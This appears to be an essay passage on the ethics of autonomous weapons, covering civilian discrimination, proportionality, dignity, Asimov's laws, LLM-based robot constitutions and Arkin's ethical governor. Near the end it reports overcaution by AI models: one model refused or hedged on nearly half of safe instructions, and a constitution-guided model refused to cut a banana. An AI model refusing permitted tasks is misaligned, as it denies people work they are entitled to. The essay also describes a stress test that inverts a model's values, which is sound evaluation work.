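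A programmer can easily write an instruction not to shoot civilians, but even with perfect cameras, a robot would need a rule for deciding who they are. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 addition to the conventions defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant, which doesn't help a programmer. The addition also says to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which is a usable instruction and suits Arkin's cautious robot well. But somebody must still decide how much doubt should stop the robot from firing, because it will always have some.

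Sharkey used "common sense" to mean an understanding of what people intend and what is going on around them. In *Killing Made Easy* he gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and of insurgents burying their dead. The children are a problem of knowledge, and a soldier might not know that the rifles were empty either. The burial is partly a question of mercy, since a decent officer might refuse to order an attack on fighters at a graveside even if the law permitted it.

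John Canning, a US Navy engineer, suggested avoiding the problem by having robots attack only weapons, not people. Sharkey replied that a robot could seldom hit a rifle without hitting the person holding it, and might not identify weapons correctly. He imagined a little girl offering a robot her ice cream and the robot mistaking the cone for a gun. Lin and colleagues accepted that the proposal only postpones the problem, but thought the extra layer of protection made it worth considering.

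Arkin and Sharkey were closer on the facts than their conclusions suggest. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Sharkey conceded that if all fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, robots might pose much the same problems as ordinary bombardment. Arkin intended his robots for wars between states, not the insurgencies of the time. They would work alongside soldiers in narrow situations where only a few moral rules apply, which he called "bounded morality". Both therefore thought a robot would do much better on a conventional front line than in a town full of insurgents, but Sharkey worried that armies wanted to use robots in such towns.

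Sharkey also disliked Arkin's language. He wrote that calling a robot "humane" suggests kindness and mercy that no machine has, and may lead officers and politicians to trust it too much. This is good advice about words, but it does not refute Arkin's main claim. One can describe the robot as a device with safety constraints and still ask whether fewer civilians would die if an army used it.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

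Lin and colleagues thought that some critics demanded too much of robots. Soldiers also mistake civilians for fighters, so requiring 100% accuracy would hold machines to a standard that no army meets. They described a robot entering a building where terrorists are hiding. A girl runs towards it, chasing a ball. A frightened soldier might shoot her, but they thought a robot might be less likely to, because it would not overreact. If a robot probably did no worse than a soldier, they thought, that was perhaps good enough until the technology improved.

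They were right to reject perfection as the standard, but the example assumes the ability in dispute. Calmness helps only if the robot can recognise a child, or has orders to hold its fire when it is unsure. A robot programmed to treat anyone who runs at it as an attacker would shoot the girl without panicking. Sharkey also warned that a machine can go wrong in ways that no human would. An army that installs one program in a thousand robots installs the same fault in all of them, whereas a nervous soldier is only one soldier among many.

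The average error rate can also mislead, because the share of a robot's targets who are civilians depends on how many civilians are around it. Suppose a machine classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. In a town of 10,000 people where 1 in 100 is a fighter, it would mark 95 fighters as targets but also 495 civilians, so more than four in five of its targets would be civilians. Among 10,000 people on a front line where 99 in 100 are fighters, the same machine would mark 9,405 fighters and 5 civilians. The same arithmetic applies to human soldiers, but it means that a good result in one kind of war is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in another.

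### What better recognition changes

Machine vision has improved much faster than Sharkey expected. In 2012 he thought robots might gain a limited ability to discriminate, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. By 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell was describing machine recognition of faces and gaits as superhuman, though he added that this did not yet mean robots could tell combatants from civilians. In 2026, software that tracks people and vehicles in live video is an ordinary commercial product. General-purpose AI models can describe an unfamiliar photograph in plain language, and in good light they would seldom mistake an ice cream for a gun.

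This greatly weakens Sharkey's claim about the senses. It also changes the problem of definition, because modern systems learn from labelled examples, so a programmer need not describe what a civilian looks like. But people still choose the labels. If they label every young man near a weapons store as a fighter, the machine will learn to do the same, and the error may be hard to find by inspecting the program. Sharkey's suspicion that common sense might be beyond any feasible computer also looks much weaker now that AI models can answer ordinary questions about what people in a scene are probably trying to do.

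Recognizing people correctly in clear photographs is weak evidence that a machine can do so in battle. Smoke, darkness and damaged cameras make the task harder, and the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. Fighters can dress as farmers, or give farmers something to carry that looks like a rocket launcher. A useful test would compare how often the machine and trained soldiers wrongly mark civilians when they see the same scenes under these conditions.

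Some of the relevant facts are also not visible. No camera can show that a distant rifle is empty, or that the man holding it intends to surrender once his commander looks away. Better perception may help a robot judge when to wait, but it cannot supply these facts. Even if a weapon recognised the school under the radar, the harder question of whether to attack the radar anyway would remain.

### Whether to attack at all

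Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is finding the weapon and angle of attack that will do the least harm to civilians, once someone has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". Sharkey imagined a strike near a school with 200 children inside. The software might recommend a different bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack near the school at all.

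A simple rule shows where the difficulty lies. Let *H* be the expected civilian harm, *A* the military advantage if the attack succeeds, and *p* the probability that the target is really there. An attack is proportionate only if

*H* ≤ *k* × *p* × *A*,

where *k* is the amount of civilian harm that a unit of military advantage can justify. Bugsplat reduces *H* from 200 deaths to 50. It gives no value for *k*, and neither do the laws of war, which forbid only harm that is "excessive". Lin and colleagues ran into the same gap when they asked whether an army may kill one high-ranking enemy at the cost of five civilians, and noted that a robot might need an exact number.

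The other quantities are hard to estimate as well. Sharkey described a CIA drone attack in Afghanistan in which the operators mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and killed three people. By later accounts, the three were local men collecting scrap metal. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to settle family quarrels or cancel gambling debts. A better camera might have helped in Afghanistan, but it would not reveal that an informant owes the suspect money. The advantage *A* is no easier to estimate, since killing a commander may weaken his unit or bring it a hundred recruits.

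People made these mistakes, and Sharkey admitted that commanders have no objective measure of proportionality either. That they decide subjectively doesn't mean a machine could do so just as well. A machine that learned from thousands of past decisions would only acquire the value of *k* that earlier commanders had used, including the careless ones. If a commander instead set the value before each mission, a person would make the moral choice, but without knowing what the robot would find, such as a school marked empty on the map but full that morning.

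Sharkey's objection is therefore strong when military gain and civilian harm are closely balanced, and he is right that a responsible commander should weigh the particular attack in such cases. The objection is much weaker when no civilians are near, as with an enemy warship far out at sea with only its own crew aboard. Better recognition will make more cases easy, because the robot will know more often that no civilians are present, but it cannot determine how many children's deaths would be justified by destroying a radar.

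### The right to life and human dignity

Even if a robot could meet all these objections, some critics would still oppose it because they think it wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross on its blog, recounts that Asaro, Human Rights Watch and the former UN investigator Christof Heyns all appealed to human dignity. Heyns made the point about police use of such machines, which he called an affront to the dignity of the people they were used against.

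In 2008 Lin, Bekey and Abney briefly considered whether robots that make ethical decisions might affront human dignity, or cross a threshold that would inevitably lead to catastrophe. They replied that without more detail such worries seemed to commit the slippery slope fallacy. That is a reasonable answer to the prediction of catastrophe, but it does not address the complaint about dignity, which is that the killing itself wrongs the victim even if nothing worse follows.

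Lin took the complaint much more seriously at a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2015. In his statement, *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, he began with the claim that autonomous weapons violate the right to life, which is puzzling because the laws of war let soldiers kill one another. He suggested that the critics really meant a right to dignity, which a person keeps even when he may lawfully be killed. For instance, a state that executes a murderer must still do it humanely.

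Critics said that dignity required accountability, a remedy for victims, and respect. Lin thought that a state might meet the first two demands by naming a responsible person in advance, even if this was unfair to that person. Respect was harder to provide, because a computer does not understand what it means to kill someone. But he doubted that war had ever met this standard. Few soldiers reflect on the worth of an enemy each time they pull the trigger, and some act out of hatred. Nobody expects respect from a guided missile or a war dog. He suggested that this reflection could perhaps happen earlier, among the people who design and deploy the weapon.

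His comparison with the missile is weaker than it looks, because although a missile cannot respect its target, a person usually chose that target. When an autonomous weapon picks a man out of a crowd, perhaps nobody has considered whether he in particular should die, and its designers certainly have not. However, artillery crews have long fired at map squares without knowing who was in them.

Lin used two German cases to show that dignity can override security. The first article of Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable. A 2005 law allowed the German air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner before it hit a building. The courts struck it down in 2006, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and weighed their lives as numbers. In 2004 they had also struck down a law that allowed broad eavesdropping in suspects' homes. Lin acknowledged that neither case matches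 a robot attacking enemy soldiers, since the passengers were innocent and the homes were private. Still, he thought one could argue that a computer treats people as even less than objects, because it handles only numbers.

He also considered the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that places armed conflict under the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". He found it even vaguer than the idea of dignity, and warned that opinion surveys may reflect only ignorance or prejudice. He concluded that these ideas were reasonable but had to be defined more sharply before they could support a ban. Otherwise they amounted to a "yuck" factor, like the disgust people once felt at organ transplants. But he also saw that while engineers may solve technical problems over time, a real offence against dignity would remain however well the robot worked.

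Lin had therefore come to take the argument more seriously, though he still did not accept it. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics usually admitted, but argued that such weapons fail to express respect for enemy fighters, or even express disrespect. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) rejects the distinction between these weapons and accepted ones. On that view, an army's decision to use robots because they will kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect.

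The reply is persuasive when the robot is the only way to spare the civilians, because they have dignity too, and it would be strange to let them die so that a person could choose which enemy to shoot. But often a person could approve the attack with no more risk to anyone, and then even a modest claim about the enemy's dignity is enough reason to require a person's approval.

Lin also suggested that Arkin's first advantage, that a robot has no life of its own to defend, counts against making robots lethal. If it is better to wound an enemy than to kill him, a robot may not need to shoot to kill. A soldier aims at the chest because a wounded man can still shoot back. A robot could often take that risk, though not when the wounded man is aiming at somebody else.

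## Choosing the rules a robot should follow

An army that lets a robot use force, even in a narrow setting, still has to tell it what to refuse. Engineers work best from a clear specification, but Lin and colleagues observed that nobody has one for moral behaviour in general, and that there is no agreement on whose morality it should contain. They devoted a chapter of their 2008 Navy report to the problem and credited much of the chapter to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* came out around the same time.

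They gave little space to the worry that right and wrong may vary between cultures. A US military robot would follow the US military's code in any case. It would also do only a few specific jobs, such as patrolling a border, so its programmers could start with the rules for those jobs.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

In a top-down approach, the designer starts from an ethical theory, works out what a computer would have to know and calculate to apply it, and writes the software accordingly. In a bottom-up approach, the designer puts the robot through many situations and rewards behaviour that people find praiseworthy, hoping the robot will learn good habits as a child does. A hybrid approach combines the two.

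A top-down designer of an armed robot that guards a gate might program it never to fire at someone who is surrendering. A bottom-up designer might run the robot through thousands of simulated encounters and penalize it whenever it shot someone it shouldn't have. A hybrid designer could use the simulations to teach the robot to recognize a surrender, and keep the rule against firing so that it applied whatever else the robot had learned.

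### The trouble with Asimov's laws

The most famous top-down rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which he set out in the 1942 short story *Runaround*. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

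Lin and colleagues described how Asimov's laws fail, including several ways that Asimov had found himself. A robot that doesn't know a glass of water is contaminated can hand it to a thirsty man and poison him. Asimov later reworded the First Law to forbid only harm that the robot knew about. But then a criminal could divide a murder among several robots. One puts down the dynamite, another attaches a cord and a third lights it, and none of them knows enough to refuse.

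The clause about inaction also causes problems. A robot that must prevent all harm might keep people from working near X-ray machines because of a small risk of cancer, and it would never do its own work. Asimov tried dropping the clause, but a robot could then start an automatic gun, watch a civilian wander into the line of fire and let the gun keep firing, since the robot would only be failing to act.

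A robot also has to recognise when a rule applies. It might, for example, mistake a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier for an attacker.

Some of these cases are more damaging than others. The surgeon and water cases are problems of knowledge, and machines now recognise what people are doing much better than they did in 2008. The dynamite plot would also fool people, since a courier seldom knows what is in a parcel. The X-ray machine is the hardest case for a programmer, because a robot given the exact risk of cancer would still need a standard for how much risk is too much.

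Adding more laws has not helped much. Asimov put a "Zeroth Law" above the others that let a robot harm individuals to save humanity, but a robot would have no reliable way to tell when humanity was in danger. In 1994 Roger Clarke published a longer set, which included a law against building robots that were not subject to the laws, and admitted that serious problems remained. None of these additions would make the laws suitable for a weapon, because the First Law forbids a robot to harm people.

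### Kant, consequences and learning

The philosopher Immanuel Kant offered a more general test, that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow and never treat a person merely as a means. Stealing fails the test because universal theft would destroy the idea of property. Lin and colleagues thought such rules were hard to apply and took no account of consequences. For instance, a robot that could never lie could not mislead a death squad about where a family was hiding.

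They also objected that a military robot with a "slave morality", which takes its goals from a commander, lacks the autonomy Kant had in mind, and they called this objection apparently conclusive. It is much weaker than they thought, because a rule can restrain a machine that never chose it, and they went on to recommend rules themselves.

Utilitarians would have the robot choose whichever action does the most good overall. This looks easier to program, but nobody can calculate all the effects of an action, and a robot that tried might not finish before it needed to act. Utilitarianism could also justify executing an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot.

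If a robot learns from experience, its designer doesn't have to write down the rules, but somebody still has to decide what to reward. Lin and colleagues made this point about robots that engineers might breed by simulated evolution, with the slogan "survival of the most moral". To select the most moral robots, the engineers would already need a definition of "moral" that a computer could use.

A robot that relies on experience alone also has no rule to fall back on when it meets something new. For example, it may have learned to patrol empty farmland and then come across a wedding where the guests are firing rifles into the air. Its officers may not be able to find out why it acted as it did, since a neural network doesn't produce an explanation of its choices.

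### A robot with a soldier's virtues

Lin and colleagues therefore preferred a hybrid, with Aristotle's virtue ethics as its moral theory. In virtue ethics, a person considers what character an act would reveal, and becomes brave or honest largely through practice. This suited a hybrid because a robot could acquire virtues by learning, while its designers used a list of virtues to evaluate what it had learned.

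It also suited soldiers, because virtues depend partly on a person's role. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue in a rifleman. An army would have little use for a robot that was kind to everyone, so Lin and colleagues wanted one that was fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and able to tell them apart reliably. They did not think every trait useful to a role was a true virtue, though, since lacking a conscience may make a hitman better at his job without making him a better person.

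An engineer asked to build a virtuous robot might reasonably reply that they would not know what code to write. To reward a robot for mercy in training, somebody must first mark which of its actions were merciful, and Lin and colleagues had found the same difficulty in simulated evolution. Virtue ethics helps more with deciding where to use the robot. Lin and colleagues suggested giving it a "virtuous partial character" and sending it only into situations where that character would work. This is sensible, but an army could adopt the same restriction with any other moral theory.

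### The law as a substitute for morality

Lin and colleagues accepted that the software of the time could not support any of these theories. As an interim measure, they proposed programming a robot with the laws of war and its mission's rules of engagement, as a "proxy" for a full morality. Lawyers and officers have already written these rules, and an engineer can code them without settling which moral theory is true. What is legal in war is also a reasonable approximation of what is right. If a mission's rules of engagement broke the laws of war, a properly programmed robot would refuse to follow them.

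At this point they claimed that the rules make clear what is legal, but later in the report they warned that the rules leave much room for vague or contradictory instructions. One example was their question about killing one high-ranking enemy when five civilians would also die.

Suppose a robot finds an enemy general in a house with five civilians. Lin and colleagues mentioned two possible rules. One forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths exceed the combatant deaths, and the other forbids it if they exceed half the combatant deaths. Both would forbid attacking the house. But because they compare only the numbers of deaths and leave out the attack's purpose, both would also let the robot bomb a depot where 100 army clerks work alongside 49 civilians, even if destroying it would hardly affect the war.

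The army could fix this by giving the general more weight. If he counts as 20 soldiers, the stricter rule permits up to 10 civilian deaths and the robot may destroy the house, but if he counts as 8, the limit is 4 and it may not. The laws of war don't specify his weight, so the programmer must still make the moral judgement that following the law was meant to avoid.

The substitute works much better for absolute prohibitions, such as the one on attacking people who have surrendered. An army could also do without the missing number by forbidding the robot to attack whenever it predicts any civilian deaths, and leaving all other cases to a person. This rule would rule out some lawful attacks, but a programmer could write it.

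*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to apply law to robots that plan by predicting the results of their actions. According to the paper, compliance with an apparently clear-cut rule can vary widely depending on how it is measured. For example, a robot that must stay two metres from people may pass if an inspector measures from its body but fail if he measures from its outstretched arm.

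### Why Arkin coded the law

Arkin also chose existing law over a moral theory. One reason, given in Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, is that countries have already agreed on the laws of war. These laws also combine ideas that philosophers usually keep separate. They give civilians a right not to be attacked, whatever an army might gain, but their rule of proportionality requires weighing consequences.

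Another reason is that the laws and rules of engagement state fairly explicitly what a soldier must or must not do, so Arkin and colleagues could write each prohibition as a simple logical condition, such as whether a target is close to a cultural landmark. They thought healthcare and more intimate relationships between people and robots would need deeper reasoning about duties and permissions.

In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Weng (2017) asked Arkin how he had turned laws written in ordinary language into a machine-readable form. Arkin replied that he had not tried to code all of them, because he thought it impossible, at that point, to capture all human morality or even all the laws of war. Following his idea of "bounded morality", he coded only the rules that mattered for a particular mission, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He also liked explicit logic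 because its decisions can be explained to a person afterwards, whereas a neural network may give good results with no explanation.

This puts Arkin much closer to a pure top-down approach than Lin and colleagues. He told Weng that he had largely kept machine learning out of the military system because he feared that a robot in the field would start to generalise from its approved targets to others. He was right to be careful, because a weapon that keeps learning after its tests is no longer the weapon the army tested. Recognising people and vehicles now depends on machine learning, but an army can finish that training before the mission and then freeze the result.

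When Arkin's group adapted the design for patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers, it replaced the laws of war with guides to occupational therapy. This shows that the method can work in other fields, but only where a profession has already written down how to behave, which rules out settings like a family kitchen.

### Whose morality is it?

Sharkey objected to looking for morality in the machine at all. He wrote that people devised the laws of war and that people, not machines, will understand them and the reasons for applying them. He pointed out that Arkin's software had no method for interpreting the laws in a particular context or for choosing between laws that conflicted in a new situation.

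Sharkey explained his view with the example of a care home. The owner saves money by turning down the heating in winter, and elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then forces him to install a thermostat with a permanent safe setting. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or accuse it of behaving unethically if someone changed the setting. Sharkey thought that a robot following programmed instructions was more complex than the thermostat, but no more moral.

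He used the terms "operational morality" and "functional morality" for this distinction, as Lin and colleagues had, but he defined them differently. Lin and colleagues used them to separate simple robots from sophisticated ones. In their account, a robot is operationally moral if its designers can foresee every situation it will face and program a suitable response. It needs functional morality, a capacity of its own to assess moral considerations, once it becomes too autonomous or complex for that, or goes somewhere its designers did not expect.

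Sharkey used "operational morality" for the ethical conduct of the people who commission, handle and deploy a robot. He argued that functional morality assumes the robot itself has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions, and he denied that robots had either.

Lin and colleagues and Sharkey could agree about all of a robot's code and still describe the robot differently. If it checks a list of prohibitions before it fires, Lin and colleagues could credit it with a little functional morality because it works out which rules apply, while Sharkey would compare it to a thermostat.

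Lin and colleagues argued that a robot needs more moral ability because it might meet a situation that nobody foresaw, while Sharkey saw that possibility as a reason not to send it. He cited a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, warned that treating machines as moral reasoners distracts from designing suitable rules of engagement.

Sharkey's thermostat example is a poor guide to design, though he is right that the owner, not the thermostat, is responsible for the cold. A heating system that detected a resident shivering and warmed her room would serve her better than one with a fixed setting, whether or not anyone calls the system moral. Similarly, a robot that can detect when its instructions don't suit the situation would serve people better than one that can't.

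### Rules in plain English

When a writer asked roboticists in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, they replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed this obstacle. A developer can now write a set of rules, known as a constitution, in ordinary sentences and put it at the start of the instructions to the model that controls the robot.

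At Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared 339 rule sets in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. People, including Asimov, wrote some of them. For others, one model proposed changes to photographs of homes and offices, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and a second model made the changes. The first model then wrote rules to prevent whatever might go wrong. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Software merged thousands of these rules and amended them by looking for cases where they failed.

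To test a rule set, Sermanet and colleagues gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove still on, and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. When they gave it no rules, they asked whether the instruction was undesirable. They scored the answers against 1,140 judgements they had collected from people. They then repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the rules.

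| Rule set | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person", after one amendment | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Asimov's laws do surprisingly well here, given that he invented them to go wrong in stories. However, with 1,140 judgements, a score near 84% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so their lead over no rules at all may be chance. Amending the laws made them do worse. A robot forbidden to injure people would refuse to perform life-saving surgery because it involves cutting the patient, so one amendment required the robot to minimise harm instead. The change is sensible, but each new qualification may also have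 given the model more room to misjudge ordinary cases.

The "Good Person" rules are only two lines long and rely on the model's sense of what is good. They work about as well as the longest set until somebody corrupts that sense. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, is more likely to keep working after that because the model can apply it without any idea of goodness. The best generated set is the kind of hybrid Lin and colleagues wanted, combining rules drawn from examples with a model that has learned enough to interpret them. But it is far too long for most people to read, and its result is probably inflated because it was picked as the best of 339 sets on the same questions.

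The model can still misinterpret its constitution. In a live demonstration, it refused to let someone cut a banana because the constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it treated the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues counted the egg objection as a moral judgement on which people differ.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) reported higher scores on dilemmas from 824 works of science fiction and popular science. The model's answers matched people's 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one, while the decisions of the machines in the original works matched only 21.2% of the time. But they kept only the answers on which people had reached a consensus, which leaves out the dilemmas where a robot would most need guidance. With a constitution that required an armed robot to avoid "excessive" harm, the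 robot's decision about the general and the five civilians would still depend on what the model had learned in training.

AI models also break rules that contain exact numbers. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The leading models identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time, but they had trouble applying a limit to the objects in a picture, as in the earlier example of the surgeon's knife.

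The models of late 2026 are better at refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them without constitutions on 1,632 tasks in generated scenes. A model had to identify the danger, choose the right kind of response (such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or calling for a person) and propose a workable action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting all three right in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of tasks that unfolded over several images.

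It never agreed to a harmful request, but in the single-image tasks it refused, questioned or put conditions on 49.2% of the instructions it could safely have carried out as given. Cui and colleagues then trained two small models on 40,000 examples. Both became more accurate overall, but they also handed more tasks to a person when they could have recovered from a mistake by themselves. A household robot that keeps stopping during safe chores is unlikely to hurt anyone while it waits, but its owner may soon try to turn the caution off.

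## Checking each use of force before it happens

Arkin designed the ethical governor to apply rules before a robot acts. It is a separate piece of software that checks every shot the robot proposes to take and blocks it unless it passes a series of tests. He built a prototype at Georgia Tech with Patrick Ulam, a graduate student, and Brittany Duncan, an undergraduate. A three-year Army grant of $300,000 paid for the project. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that this was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, and that Arkin suspected the amount reflected how enthusiastic the department was about the subject.

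### Between the controller and the weapon

In Arkin's design, the governor sits between the robot's existing behavioural controller (the software that picks its next action) and its actuators (the motors and weapon releases that carry the action out). When the governor receives a command to fire, it either passes the command on, changes the weapon or the aim, or substitutes a non-lethal action. It does not look for targets or plan the mission. When it blocks a shot, it reports the rule responsible to the planning software and the operator so that they can try something else.

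Arkin's ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which two weighted balls spin on a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The governor only keeps the engine's speed within limits that an engineer has set, and Arkin wanted to keep a robot's use of force within legal limits in the same way. The comparison describes the ethical governor's position well, but it makes the software look better than it is, because Watt's device responds to the engine's actual speed, while the ethical governor responds to a description of the battlefield that other software has produced.

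A separate check is practical because an army could fit it to an existing robot and engineers could test it without taking apart the rest of the software. Arkin told Weng that he also wanted to put constraints inside each of the robot's individual behaviours, so that it would seldom select an unlawful shot. For the demonstrations, however, his group set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block.

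The veto means that a robot may refuse an order. Arkin had surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public online about this, and he summarised the results in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report to the Army. Of those who answered, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure is a poor guide to what most people think. In Arkin's design, two people acting together could overrule the robot's refusal.

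### From evidence to permission

The governor does nothing until people have authorised the robot to use lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for the mission. After that, it follows the same steps each time the controller generates a command to fire.

The check begins with a program that turns the robot's sensor data, maps, mission instructions and proposed shot into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". The program posts these statements on a shared list, which Arkin's group called a blackboard. It makes a new list for every proposed shot, so permission for one shot does not carry over to the next, when an ambulance may have arrived.

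Recognition is never certain, so the design requires the vision software to attach a degree of certainty to each target. Officers set a threshold before the mission, and the governor treats a target as identified only if the certainty is above it. Otherwise the robot holds its fire and may manoeuvre for a better look.

The governor then fetches the rules. The laws of war are in its long-term memory, because they apply to every mission and seldom change, and two people must approve any alteration to them. The mission's rules of engagement are in short-term memory, where officers can replace them before the next mission. Each rule is a short record. It states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, what it means in ordinary English, whether it is switched on, and the logical condition under which it applies. The rule that protects churches, museums and monuments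 has this condition:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both statements are on the blackboard, the prohibition applies and the robot must not fire.

Let *T* mean that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Let *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on be the prohibitions, *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on the obligations, and *C* the statement that the robot can attack without excessive harm to civilians. The governor allows the shot only if

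*T* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *C*.

The robot may use force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If the robot finds a lawful target that nobody has told it to attack, it carries on with its mission. If a prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls for friendly troops to take him prisoner.

Requiring an obligation to attack goes further than the law, which permits soldiers to attack enemy troops but seldom obliges them to. This is one of the best features of the design, because the officers who write the mission's orders choose what to attack. But an obligation also removes some of the mercy that soldiers can show. A soldier with a lawful shot at an enemy washing in a river may decide to let him live. The governor would block that shot only if somebody had already written a rule against it.

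The last condition, *C*, requires a search. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every position from which the robot could release it successfully. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, such as one that would damage a hospital. For each remaining position it calculates a "carnage" score, which combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest score. If that score is too high for the importance of the target, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the robot does not fire.

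### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's robot simulator. A simulated drone flew along a set route carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It could attack only inside two zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. The group rated the military necessity of the targets in the area at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

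In the first scenario, the drone identified enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in the cemetery, and its controller proposed to attack them. The blackboard held four relevant statements: the target was inside the zone, the drone had identified it, it was a gathering of troops, and it was close to a cultural landmark. The last statement triggered the prohibition on attacking cultural property. The governor blocked the attack and reported the reason to the planning software, and the drone resumed its mission.

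The governor blocked the attack because of the cemetery, not the funeral. This prohibition would not have applied if the soldiers had buried their dead in an open field inside the zone, but it would protect a mortar crew firing from among the graves. Most people would want the attack blocked because of the funeral, which is not part of the rule.

In the second scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with the hospital to its west, the apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and the mission's orders contained the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore began its search with the GBU-12. It rejected a release position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It also had to keep the apartment building out of the area of structural damage, because so much harm was unacceptable for a target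 of this importance. It found a position that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might still die because no position removed all risk to civilians.

The group deserves credit for choosing an example in which a civilian might die, because it shows that the governor's purpose is to enforce a limit on harm that somebody has set. If that limit is above zero, the governor will sometimes permit the death of a taxi driver.

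### Who decides how much harm is too much

The limit for the convoy came from a table. Arkin's group called its values purely hypothetical.

| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
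| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With the table, people settle Sharkey's hard problem of proportionality, which is whether to attack at all. They rate the importance of the target, fill in the cells, and have to decide how many deaths count as "low", while the software only looks up the result.

Using this table is more honest than claiming that a program can calculate the right answer. Lawyers can also read the table before the war, argue about a cell and have it changed, which they can't do with a commander's private judgement. But the table is crude. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits, so the difference between them has no effect. Level 5 allows even high civilian harm, with no ceiling. An officer who rates an enemy headquarters at 5 removes this safeguard almost entirely, although the separate prohibitions on hitting hospitals and churches still apply.

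The rating also averages over situations that may differ a good deal. In the demonstration, a single rating covered all the small enemy units in the area, but one convoy may be carrying shells to a battery bombarding a town, and another may be carrying flour. An officer watching would probably accept more risk to the taxi to stop the shells than to stop the flour.

A more technical fault is the order in which the governor searches for a weapon. It starts with the most effective one and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable way to use it, so, as written, it never compares that weapon with a milder one. The group's sample figures, also hypothetical, show how much this could matter. The GBU-12 had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire had only a 20% chance, but its radius for civilian casualties was 20 feet, so the dangerous area was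 10,000 times smaller.

The drone carried four Hellfires. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Some commanders would accept 59% instead of 90% to spare the people in the taxi, and others would not. The algorithm does not make this comparison, because it has already selected the bomb.

Arkin adopted Walzer's requirement that soldiers actively reduce the danger to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. The search meets this requirement only partly, because it finds the least harmful position for one weapon but doesn't compare weapons. A programmer could easily make it try every weapon before choosing. If a milder weapon worked just as well, the choice would be obvious. If it worked less well, somebody would have to make another moral judgment and set a number for how much chance of success the army should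 give up to save a civilian.

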